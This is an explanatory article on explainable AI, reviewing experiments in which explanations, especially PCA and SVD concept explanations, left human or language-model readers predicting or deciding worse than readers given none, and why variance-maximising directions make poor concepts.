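# Explanations that leave users worse off than no explanation, and how to detect them

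## What it means for an explanation to leave its reader worse off

A machine-learning model that classifies text, images or records usually performs millions of numerical operations, and nobody can learn how it behaves by reading them. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make such models understandable to the people who build, use or audit them. Its explanations include attributions, which mark the words or pixels that contributed most to an output; rationales, which justify the output in ordinary sentences; and concept explanations, which describe the model's internal state through properties a person might recognise, such as dentistry or legal work.

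Researchers have mostly judged concept explanations by how well they preserve the information inside the model, or by how simple they are. Experiments that test explanations of any kind on readers are rarer. In some of them, readers given an explanation predicted the model's behavior less accurately, or made worse decisions with its advice, than readers given none.

### Harm as a comparison

A claim that an explanation harmed its readers needs other readers who did without it. Call the model whose behaviour the explanation describes the task model, and the person or language model that tries to predict its outputs the simulator. Two groups of simulators study the same inputs together with the outputs the task model gave. One group also receives the explanation. Each simulator then faces new inputs and names the output it expects from the task model. If f stands for the task model and ψ for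 the simulator, then

simulation accuracy = (number of new inputs x on which ψ(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of new inputs).

This formula does not include the input's true class, so when the task model misclassifies a surgeon's biography as a physician's, the simulator scores a point for answering "physician".

Suppose simulators without the explanation correctly predict the task model's output on 68 of 100 new inputs, and matched simulators with the explanation do so on 63. The difference is 63 − 68 = −5 percentage points, and the ratio is 63 ÷ 68 = 0.93. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, define an explanation's usefulness as the ratio, where 1 means no effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the difference, where 0 means no effect. The two measures always agree on the direction of an effect, but the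 ratio makes a given loss look larger when the baseline is low. A five-point loss gives a ratio of 0.94 from a baseline of 90% and 0.90 from a baseline of 50%.

A five-point gap in accuracy on 100 inputs proves little. If the guesses are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, which is larger than the gap, and each group would need roughly 700 guesses for a gap of that size to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. An explanation therefore counts as harmful when accuracy with it is reliably lower than the no-explanation baseline, which is the accuracy of matched readers given the same task and examples. Matching matters as much as the number of guesses because, if only the group with the explanation had also seen twenty worked examples, those examples could raise its accuracy enough to hide a loss caused by the explanation.

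An explanation that fails to help is different from one that does harm, but the two are easy to confuse in a table of scores. Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods with 241 participants, using photographs of two species of fox from ImageNet, a large image collection. Every method had a ratio between 0.90 and 1.00. Grad-CAM had the lowest, below the 0.93 of the invented example, but an analysis of variance across the eight conditions found no reliable difference (F(7,233) = 1.26, p > .05). The heatmaps therefore gave these participants no detectable help. Whether they did harm remains unclear, because with about 30 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest loss. On another task, telling a biased classifier's "husky" photographs from its "wolf" ones, Grad-CAM reached 1.34.

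The same experiment included a placebo explanation, a heatmap computed from the image alone, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the task model. The placebo's ratio was 0.95 on the dogs and wolves, 0.94 on the foxes and 1.02 on a third task with leaves. Colin and colleagues took this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. They may be right, but in the pairwise comparisons in their main text, they report reliable differences only for methods that beat the baseline. The placebo result therefore suggests harm but does not meet the definition.

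Explanations do reliably hurt some language models acting as simulators. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of explanation prompt with matched baselines. Four of the five significantly lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four simulators tested, while the other three mostly gained a little from concept explanations, generally one to three points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse pattern for explanations from language models trained to describe what would change their own behaviour. Those descriptions helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Whether an explanation does harm therefore depends on the reader and the task, and a result for one simulator is weak evidence about another.

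### Predicting the model and deciding with its help

Simulation accuracy measures whether a reader can predict the task model's output. A doctor using a diagnostic model, however, needs to know whether the patient is ill. To measure the accuracy of such decisions, researchers give participants the model's advice, ask for a final decision and compare it with the truth. The definition of harm is the same, except that the baseline is now the accuracy of people who see the same advice without an explanation.

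*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the distinction. Here f(x) is the true label of an input and g(x) is the model's prediction, so the model errs wherever f(x) ≠ g(x). A reader may understand g well and f poorly, and Chen and colleagues argue that explanations alone cannot close that gap. Existing methods derive explanations mostly from g, and the argument assumes that g(x) is already the best prediction the model can offer. An explanation computed from g can then improve the reader's understanding of g, but it provides no independent evidence about f. To catch an error, the reader must use her own knowledge. For example, knowing where the prostate is lets her distrust a cancer prediction based on a different part of the scan. The conclusion depends on the assumption about g, and Chen and colleagues say that their experiments with human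 participants support the theorems but do not directly substantiate them.

This explains why a gain on the first outcome need not lead to a gain on the second, and an experiment on apartment prices shows that it can even accompany a loss. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 1,250 people online and gave most of them help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Some participants saw a version with two features and others a version with eight. Within each version, half saw the coefficients and half saw a black box. All versions predicted the same prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

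Participants who saw the two coefficients of the small model predicted its prices with less error than the other groups did (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it set far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see coefficients, pooled across the small and large models, corrected this price less than those with the black box did (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). Their final estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms were also further from the actual sale price than the black-box group's. A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to the national median gave the same results. Someone who ran only the simulation test would have recommended showing the two coefficients.

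The wrong baseline can also make an explanation look helpful for decisions when it is not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions in stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Compared with working alone, people with explanations gained almost twelve points, but all of that gain came when they saw the AI's answer, before the explanation. The 1.0-point drop after the explanation was not significant (p = .960), so by the definition above, the explanation was useless here rather than harmful.

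### From activations to a concept explanation

In interpretability, the comparison with no explanation has produced its most awkward results for concept explanations, which also have more places than most for an error to enter. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing concept explanations with language models as simulators, used a task in which a model reads short biographies and names each person's occupation from a set of ten, including dentist, surgeon and professor. For each biography, the model computes a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and its final layer turns them into an occupation. The explanation describes what happens between the activations and the answer, and it takes three stages to build.

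In the first stage, decomposition, an algorithm takes the activations for many biographies and looks for a set of directions in activation space that can be combined to represent each biography. Each direction is a "concept", though at this point it is only an unnamed list of numbers.

The second stage gives the direction a concept label. The simplest method in *ConSim* lists the five words that activate the concept most strongly and, if the concept can take negative values, the five that activate it least. In Poché and colleagues' example, concept 12 received the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and concept 14 received "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india".

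The third stage gives each concept an importance score, a signed number for how strongly the concept pushes the model towards or away from an occupation. *ConSim* multiplies the concept's activation by the gradient, which is how fast the occupation's score rises as the activation rises. For example, if concept 12 has activation 2 in a biography and each extra unit would add 0.4 to the score for "dentist", its importance is 0.8. If the absolute values of all the concepts' importances add up to 2, concept 12's share is 0.4. Simulators see this share only as a symbol, "++" if it is at least 0.3 and "+" if it is at least 0.05 but below 0.3, with matching minus signs for pushes away from the occupation. Smaller shares are not shown.

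In the printed example, concepts 12 and 14 both carry a "+" for dentist. A reader who trusts the explanation will expect the model to answer "dentist" for a biography full of dental words and, more surprisingly, to lean that way when the text mentions Indian names and cities. She sees only the words and signs and can't inspect the direction that a label describes, so she can't tell when the label fits it badly.

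Several algorithms can carry out the decomposition, and the choice among them affects the results that follow. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation, then finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. Each biography's position along a direction can be positive or negative. Singular value decomposition (SVD) also finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how large the activations are along them. *ConSim* applies SVD without first subtracting the average, so the first direction can reflect what all the biographies have in common.

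Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, so that knowing one value gives no information about the others. This is a stricter condition than PCA's, which only ensures that the values are uncorrelated. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) reconstructs each list of activations by adding concepts, never subtracting them. It requires non-negative activations, so Poché and colleagues had to modify and retrain some of their task models to use it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reproduce the activations, with a penalty that keeps most of its internal units at or near zero. It can have more units than there are activations, so that each biography activates only a few of many concepts.

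In a later test on biographies, SVD's first important concept for the dentist class was labeled "Scholarship", "Ph.D.", "Professor" and "Faculty", and the prompt presented it as opposed to the class. The SAE's first concept was labeled "D.D.S.", "Dentistry", "teeth" and "board-certified". Although a glance is a poor test of an explanation, most people would guess from one that the SAE's is better, and the overall ranking in *ConSim* supports that guess, since PCA and SVD ranked below no explanation at all.

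### Why faithfulness, plausibility and satisfaction do not settle the matter

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish two properties that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. Concept 14 is implausible as a reason to call someone a dentist, but if Indian place names do move the task model in that direction, the explanation is faithful to include it. Removing it would then make the explanation more convincing but leave the reader less informed. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case.

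There is a stronger case that faithfulness matters, because a reader can hardly learn a model's rules from a false account of them. But a faithful explanation can still be unusable, as a list of all of a network's parameters would be. The apartment experiment shows a milder form of this problem. The eight coefficients on the screen were the whole model, yet the participants who saw them predicted its prices worst of the four groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison after the fact, against the other three groups pooled. That pool includes the group that did best, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of revealing the eight coefficients.

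Studies have found different relationships between how faithful an explanation scores and how useful it is. Colin and colleagues scored heatmaps by deleting the pixels each one marked as important and recording how far the classifier's score fell. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped people, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Poché and colleagues, working with concepts and language models, found that more faithful decompositions tended to give higher simulation accuracy, although SVD did well on several of the metrics and poorly with simulators. The two studies used different material, readers and metrics, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but neither study supports using a faithfulness score in place of a test with readers.

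Plausibility is a weak stand-in, and it can also mislead. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how well an explanation convinces a person that the model's prediction is right, whether or not it is, and they consider pursuing it an ethical problem. More plausible labels also gave no advantage in the dentist example. Across the prompts that displayed the real class names for dentist, physician and surgeon, Poché and colleagues found a mean simulation accuracy of 0.712 with both the SAE's sensible words and SVD's odd ones. The simulators may have classified the biographies from their own knowledge and made little use of the concepts, but in that case the plausible labels did not affect them either.

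Asking readers whether an explanation helped them does not solve this problem. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews literature in which users' judgements of a system sometimes diverge from their measured performance or even contradict it. In the question-answering experiment described above, confidence rose over the stages, but accuracy did not improve once the explanation appeared. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in average decision accuracy from language-model explanations of varying persuasiveness. People followed the AI more often when they had the explanations, but their reliance on its wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on its correct ones.

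## Principal-component explanations that scored below no explanation

The claim that explanations built from principal components leave readers worse off rests mainly on *ConSim*, where the readers are language models, called simulators. In its largest experiment, the simulator predicted the task model's outputs slightly less well, on average, with PCA or SVD concepts than with no explanation. The effect varied a good deal with the texts and the task model, and in some cases the concepts improved the predictions.

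### What the simulator saw

Poché and colleagues used four collections of text. One holds the biographies described above. Two, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, hold film reviews that a model must classify as positive or negative. The fourth, part of Tweet Eval, holds tweets that each express one of four emotions.

Poché and colleagues used five task models. They trained two small language models, DistilBERT and T5, on each task, and only prompted the larger Llama-3-8B. For NMF, they also retrained variants of the two small models, DistilBERT+ and T5+, which set negative activations to zero. In all five models, the concepts describe the penultimate layer.

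For each pairing of a dataset with a task model, Poché and colleagues drew 40 texts, spread evenly over the classes, of which the task model had classified 20 correctly and 20 wrongly. They divided the 40 at random into 20 learning examples and 20 test inputs, and repeated the whole draw five times. They used two further draws to choose how many concepts, from 3 to 500, each decomposition should extract on each dataset, so they tested PCA with a number of concepts chosen to suit it.

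The high share of errors is deliberate. The simulator, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini, can perform these classification tasks itself. If a task model were right about 90% of biographies, a simulator that ignored the explanation and named each person's real occupation would agree with the model 90% of the time. When the task model is wrong on half the inputs, the same strategy gives about 50% agreement, and the simulator can do better only by predicting the model's mistakes. The drawback is that the test inputs differ from those a classifier usually receives. An explanation that helps with ordinary inputs but hurts with difficult ones could score as harmful here, even though most of its readers would benefit from it.

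Each test was a single prompt. In the explanation conditions, it began with a description of the task and a global explanation, which lists the concept labels and each concept's importance for each class. One version then gave only the test inputs. A second gave the 20 learning examples with the task model's outputs before the test inputs, and a third also listed the concepts that had contributed to each of those outputs. The baseline prompts left out the explanations but were otherwise the same.

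The test inputs came without explanations. If the prompt had shown that a test biography received a "+" from the dental concept, the simulator could have answered "dentist" without learning anything about the task model. This would have been label leakage, in which an explanation raises the score by giving away the answer.

Poché and colleagues also made a version of each prompt with anonymous class names, such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon", because GPT-4o-mini might otherwise rely on what it had learned about surgeons in training. At reviewers' suggestion, they added a condition that skips the decomposition and treats every neuron in the layer as a concept. The main experiment used roughly 24,000 prompts and cost about seven dollars.

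### Ranking by pairwise wins

Accuracies from different settings are hard to average, since 60% is a better result when there are ten occupations to choose from than when there are two possible verdicts on a film. Poché and colleagues therefore used a voting rule that Arthur Copeland described in 1951. Each setting, meaning one combination of dataset, task model, draw of texts, prompt and type of label, serves as a ballot that ranks the methods by accuracy. For each pair of methods, the more accurate one receives two points and the other none, or one point each if they tie. A method's win rate P against another is the percentage of the available points it receives across the settings.

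The final rank counts how many methods a given method at least equals. If M is the set of methods, then

rank of method i = (number of methods in M) + 1 − (number of methods j in M with P(i, j) ≥ 50).

The count includes the method itself, because every method ties with itself. An invented example with three methods and five settings shows how the count works. The accuracies move in steps of five percentage points because there are 20 test inputs.

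| Setting | NMF | No explanation | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 45% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| Mean | 60% | 52% | 54% |

NMF scores higher than no explanation in all five settings, for a win rate of 100, and higher than PCA in four, for a win rate of 80. No explanation has three wins and a tie against PCA, which gives it 7 out of 10 points, so its win rate is 70 and PCA's is 30. A method's rank is 4 minus the number of methods, itself included, against which it reaches a win rate of 50. NMF reaches 50 against all three methods, so its rank is 4 − 3 = 1. No explanation reaches 50 against itself and PCA, so its rank is 4 − 2 = 2. PCA reaches 50 only against itself, so its rank is 4 − 1 = 3.

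PCA comes last in this example even though its mean accuracy is two points higher than the accuracy without an explanation, because the Copeland rank counts its large win in the fifth setting the same as a narrow one. The rank shows which method tends to score higher but not by how much, so an explanation ranked "below no explanation" could be very harmful or have almost no effect.

### The overall order and the size of the loss

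*ConSim* ranked the methods as follows across all settings with GPT-4o-mini. The win rates and mean differences compare each method with no explanation, and the differences are in percentage points of simulation accuracy.

| Method | Rank | Win rate | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 65 | +7.6 |
| SAE | 2 | 57 | +3.9 |
| ICA | 2 | 57 | +3.5 |
| Raw neurons | 4 | 53 | +2.1 |
| No explanation | 5 | – | – |
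| PCA | 6 | 47 | −1.8 |
| SVD | 7 | 44 | −2.8 |

PCA's sixth place rests on a nearly even comparison, 47 to 53. Its mean loss of 1.8 points is about one more wrong answer per 55 test inputs. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points, so in many settings accuracy was higher with PCA concepts than with no explanation.

Poché and colleagues tested the pairwise differences with Student's t-test and found most of them significant at the 5 per cent level. Whether PCA's loss of 1.8 points is significant depends on how many settings count as independent. The design has 1,200 settings, which combine four datasets, five task models, five draws, six prompts with explanations and two types of label. If all 1,200 were independent, the standard error would be about 0.3 points and the loss would be clearly significant. But there are only 100 distinct sets of test inputs, each shared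 by twelve settings. If the scores in those twelve always rose and fell together, the standard error would be about 1.2 points and PCA's loss would not be significant. SVD's loss of 2.8 points would still be significant, so the evidence that SVD does harm on this mixture of tasks is firmer than the evidence against PCA.

NMF's lead of 7.6 points isn't directly comparable with the other figures in the table, because NMF could run only on DistilBERT+ and T5+. In the same comparisons, it was only one point ahead of raw neurons. This suggests that nearly any concept explanation did well on those two models, and that much of the 7.6-point lead comes from the models rather than from NMF.

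PCA and SVD also ranked below raw neurons on every dataset and every task model, so the simulator did better without any decomposition. They ranked below ICA and SAE throughout, and below NMF wherever it could run, and they stayed in the last two places with every type of label. Poché and colleagues suspect that PCA and SVD pack too much information into too few directions, an idea discussed in the next section.

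### Where PCA ranks above no explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a 2026 replication, describes the rankings in *ConSim* as consistent across datasets, task models and simulators. That is fair for PCA's place among the decompositions but less accurate for the comparison with no explanation, which is the one that matters for harm. When Poché and colleagues rank the methods separately for each dataset and each task model, the no-explanation baseline ranges from second place to last.

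| Settings included | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| IMDB | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Tweets | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT+ | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| T5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5+ | 5 | 6 | 7 |

PCA ranks above no explanation on the biographies, on DistilBERT+ and on Llama-3-8B. On the IMDB reviews, PCA ranks last and no explanation ranks second, behind NMF. SVD is more consistently poor, ranking above no explanation only on the biographies and tying with it on Llama-3-8B.

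The anonymous classes may account for part of the difference between datasets. When the prompts used real class names, explanations from the three best decompositions (NMF, SAE and ICA) had no significant effect, and Poché and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini used a shortcut instead of the concepts. When the classes were anonymous, the same explanations raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points with learning examples in the prompt and 15.0 points without them.

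Some of that gain must come from decoding the class names. Without examples, a simulator can only guess whether "Class_0" or "Class_9" means "surgeon". An explanation that links surgical words to "Class_0" solves that problem even if it conveys nothing about the task model's peculiarities. Decoding the names can help more with ten occupations, where a blind guess is right 10% of the time, than with two kinds of review, where it is right half the time. If this effect drives the ranks, even a poor explanation should look useful on the biographies and much less so on the reviews, with the four emotions in between. PCA's ranks follow that pattern, but Poché and colleagues did not test this account, and it doesn't explain the differences between task models.

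The comparison between simulators also depends on the datasets. Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two Google models, Gemini-1.5-flash and Gemini-1.5-pro, as simulators, using only the biographies and tweets, and only DistilBERT+ and T5+. They write that PCA and SVD fall below both baselines, raw neurons and no explanation. But in their table of ranks, PCA is above no explanation for all three simulators. PCA is fifth for each, while no explanation is sixth for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-flash and seventh for Gemini-1.5-pro.

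The margins in this smaller experiment are again narrow. PCA's mean advantage over no explanation was 1.0 point with Gemini-1.5-flash and 3.3 points with Gemini-1.5-pro. With Gemini-1.5-flash, SVD's win rate against no explanation was 48 even though its mean accuracy was 0.1 points higher, so the two measures can disagree in practice, as they did in the invented example. GPT-4o-mini shows the same reversal as the Gemini models, so a difference between simulators can't be the cause. The choice of material is a more likely cause, because this experiment left out both collections of film reviews, on which PCA had done worst.

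*ConSim* therefore shows that PCA and SVD concepts are less useful to these simulators than the concepts other decompositions find, on all the material tested. The evidence that they are worse than no explanation is weaker, because they were worse on film reviews and somewhat worse on tweets, but better on biographies. Poché and colleagues caution that nobody has proved that human readers would produce the same ranking.

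### People matching PCA concepts to images

The closest evidence on PCA from human participants concerns image classifiers. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared concepts from NMF, PCA and k-means clustering. K-means sorts activations into groups and treats the centre of each group as a concept. They applied all three methods to ResNet50 and Inception-V3, two networks that classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and to a second ResNet50 that they trained to recognise bird species. Participants saw each concept as five photographs with the relevant region highlighted.

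Zhang and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 157 completed the experiment. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, one for each combination of classifier and decomposition. In each trial, a participant saw a new image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five concept explanations for the same class. There were five practice images and fifteen test images. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing. They also chose test images that activated the target concept strongly, so that the concept, such as a dog's tail, would be visible in the image.

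| Classifier | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

People did better with NMF than with PCA for all three classifiers (p < 0.001 in each case). They also did better with clustering than with PCA for both versions of ResNet50 (p < 0.001), but not reliably for Inception-V3 (p = 0.754). These gaps are far larger than any in *ConSim*. PCA losing more of the classifier's information can't explain them, because Zhang and colleagues found in a separate test that predictions rebuilt from PCA concepts were the closest to the originals.

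Participants' confidence did not always follow their accuracy. On ResNet50 with ImageNet, people with PCA concepts were right about half as often as people with NMF concepts, yet the two groups reported almost the same confidence (78.3% for PCA and 77.7% for NMF). On Inception-V3, the PCA group reported slightly higher confidence, but the difference was not significant. Confidence fell along with accuracy only with the birds, where it was 61.1% for PCA and 79.5% for NMF (p = 0.002). A developer who relied on participants' reported confidence would have missed the problem in two of the three cases.

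However, the experiment can't show that PCA concepts are worse than no explanation. It had no group without explanations, and could not have had one with this task, because participants chose their answers from the explanations. The PCA groups scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, so their concepts were partly recognisable. Participants also never predicted the classifier's output. Someone could recognise a concept perfectly without knowing how the classifier uses it, and could in principle learn something useful from a concept that is hard to match to new images.

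### People misled by a matrix factorisation

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) did compare concepts with a simpler alternative in a human experiment, and found a very large loss. Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky's legs point inwards and Stretchy's outwards, but in borderline cases the leg position doesn't show which animal it is. They also tied the animal's colour and block shape to the class, and trained a classifier that learned these biases as well as the leg position.

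The researchers controlled every attribute, so they could change one at a time and record how often the classifier changed its answer. The answer changed in 41.7% of cases when they moved the legs, 7.1% when they changed the colour, 3.9% when they changed the block shape and 2.6% when they changed the background. The effects of shape and background were close in size, but only shape pushed the classifier in a fairly consistent direction. After three instruction videos, participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant. The correct answer was that legs, colour and shape were relevant, while background and posture were not.

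The 240 participants formed three equal groups. The baseline group saw a grid of 50 images in five columns, arranged by the classifier's output from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. The second group saw counterfactuals, which are images altered step by step until the classifier changes its answer. The third group saw concepts, each shown as rows of example images with the relevant regions highlighted. Sixt and colleagues then excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

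| Attribute | Baseline grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concept group was far less accurate than the baseline group (p < 0.001), as Sixt and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration. It was also less accurate than guessing, which would give 50%. A general tendency to say yes or no can't explain this result. Calling all five attributes relevant would score 60%, and calling them all irrelevant would score 40%. People in the concept group had come to believe something false about the classifier. 81% of them judged the background relevant, and only 46% said the same of the legs, which influenced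 the classifier's answer most.

The participants' written reasons show how this happened. A highlighted region can show where to look, but it cannot separate an animal's colour, block shape and posture, which all occupy the same region. One participant expected only the legs and spine to be highlighted if the legs mattered. The whole animal was highlighted every time, and the participant took this as evidence against the legs. Another noticed that the highlights covered the animal and not the background, but could not tell whether colour, shape or rotation was responsible.

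It's less clear which decomposition misled users. Sixt and colleagues adapted the method of Zhang and colleagues, but their network's activations included negative values, so they replaced NMF with what they call only "matrix factorization", which could be PCA or one of several other methods. They kept the five of ten components that correlated most with the classifier's output, but even those correlations were weak (0.21 to 0.34). The failure could therefore come from the factorisation, the weak link between the concepts and the output, or the use of highlighted regions to display the concepts. The experiment didn't vary any of these separately.

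The baseline is also not quite the one that the definition of harm requires. The grid showed people how the classifier had responded to 50 images, while the concept display did not arrange its images by the classifier's output, because the concepts were too weakly related to that output. The groups therefore differed in more than whether they saw an explanation, and part of the gap of almost 49 points may come from the information in the grid. The comparison with guessing does not depend on the grid, so it is a better reason to call this explanation harmful.

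An overall average can also hide a loss on one attribute. The group shown counterfactuals did not differ reliably from the baseline overall (p = 0.441). It did better on legs and colour but worse on the background (p = 0.033), although Sixt and colleagues had not registered these comparisons in advance. The counterfactual images contained faint changes in background colour, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned them concluded that the background mattered.

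### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compares people who saw PCA concepts with matched people who saw no explanation. Zhang and colleagues had a PCA group but no baseline. Sixt and colleagues had a baseline of sorts, but they didn't name the factorisation they used. *CRAFT* (2023) reports experiments with people that test whether concept explanations are useful in practice, but its concepts come from NMF. Poché and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had tested any concept explanation by asking readers to predict the model's outputs.

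Automatic scores are not an adequate substitute for human judgement of PCA directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored directions from PCA, ICA, NMF and clustering by how similar the five images that most strongly activate each direction are to one another. Clustering scored highest. They checked this similarity measure against human judgements of individual neurons but had no one judge the PCA directions, and agreement was only moderate even in the early layers, where it was highest.

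A direct test on people would need to be large if the effect is as small as in *ConSim*. Near 50% accuracy, a difference of 1.8 points becomes significant only with about 6,000 guesses in each group, or 300 people making 20 guesses each, assuming each person's guesses are independent of one another. A loss as large as the one with Peeky and Stretchy would show up with a few dozen people.

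## Why directions of greatest variance make poor concepts

PCA preserves a model's activations better than competing methods do because it picks the directions that reproduce the most variation. But one of these directions can mix properties that a person would keep apart. This is why people struggled to recognise PCA concepts in images, and why PCA and SVD came last among the decompositions in *ConSim*.

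### What PCA optimises

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the lists of activations for n inputs, and let ā be their average. The first principal component is the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

variance along v = (1/n) × Σᵢ [v · (aᵢ − ā)]².

The product v · (aᵢ − ā) is the position of input i along v, measured from the average. Each later component maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to all earlier ones.

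These directions also give the best reconstruction. By Pythagoras' theorem, an input's squared distance from the average is the sum of a squared distance along v and a squared distance perpendicular to v. The perpendicular part is the error left after rebuilding the activations from v alone. The sum is the same for every v, so the direction with the most variance also leaves the least error. In 1936, Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved more generally that no other set of k directions rebuilds the centred activations with a smaller total squared error than the first k components.

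The PCA formula doesn't include the task model's outputs or anything about the reader. If activations vary widely in a way that doesn't affect the final layer's output, PCA will still give that variation a prominent component.

Other decompositions start from the same goal and add restrictions. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) writes them all as one problem. Given a matrix A of activations with one row per input, the problem is to find two matrices U and V that make UVᵀ as close to A as possible. The columns of V are the concepts, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one input.

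| Method | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | VᵀV = I | Concepts are perpendicular |
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Each input gets exactly one concept |
| NMF | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | Concepts add up and never cancel |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U, with at most K non-zero entries per row | Each input gets only a few concepts |

Requiring PCA's directions to be perpendicular doesn't reduce its reconstruction accuracy, because any set of directions has a perpendicular set that spans the same space. K-means and NMF usually reconstruct less accurately with the same number of concepts, so they need some other advantage to be worth using.

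### Four images of eyes and mouths

Zhang and colleagues use a diagram to explain why PCA did poorly in their experiment. One axis measures "mouth" and the other "eyes". Their networks set negative activations to zero, so the researchers assume that only positive values represent something. PCA moves the origin to the average of the data, so one of its directions points towards negative values and, under this assumption, has no meaning.

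For example, suppose a network has two activations, one for eyes and one for mouths, and four images produce the values (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4). The average is (1.5, 1.5). The first principal component is (0.71, −0.71), or "eyes minus mouth", and the second is (0.71, 0.71), or "eyes plus mouth".

| Image (eyes, mouth) | Position on first component | Position on second component | Rebuilt from first component alone |
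|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.41 | −0.71 | (2.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 0) | 2.83 | 0.71 | (3.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 2) | −1.41 | −0.71 | (0.5, 2.5) |
| (0, 4) | −2.83 | 0.71 | (−0.5, 3.5) |

The variance is 5 along the first component and 0.5 along the second, so "eyes minus mouth" captures 5 ÷ 5.5, or 91%, of the total. A direction that measured eyes alone would capture only 50%.

Now suppose the network scores some class by the eye activation alone. Two new images with activations (3, 0) and (3, 3) both score 3. But their values on the first component are 2.12 and 0, so a reader who sees only that component will rank them far apart. She will also rank (3, 3) the same as a blank image at (0, 0), which the network scores 0.

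The missing information is in the second component, since

eyes = 1.5 + (first position + second position) ÷ √2.

This formula weights the two positions equally, although the first component has ten times the variance of the second. Shortening the explanation by dropping low-variance components therefore removes half of what the reader needs to predict the score.

First, these components mix concepts, and neither of them is "eyes". Positions along different principal components are always uncorrelated, so PCA cannot return two properties as separate components if they tend to occur together or, like eyes and mouths here, to exclude each other. Most properties that people have names for are correlated. For example, a biography that mentions teeth is more likely than others to mention a clinic.

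In some real cases, researchers know what the separate parts should be. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* (Williams and Linderman, 2021) reproduces an analysis of salamander retinal cells that combine signals from several smaller cells. NMF found components that matched the small patches of the visual field from which the smaller cells get their input, while the PCA components mixed the patches together.

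Each component also has two ends, with eyes at one and mouths at the other, and its zero point is the average image. Images at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 3) are all at zero on "eyes minus mouth", so a reader who sees a zero can't tell whether eyes are absent or cancelled out by a mouth. Rebuilding an image from the first component can also give an activation of −0.5 (last column of the table), which a network that sets negative values to zero never produces.

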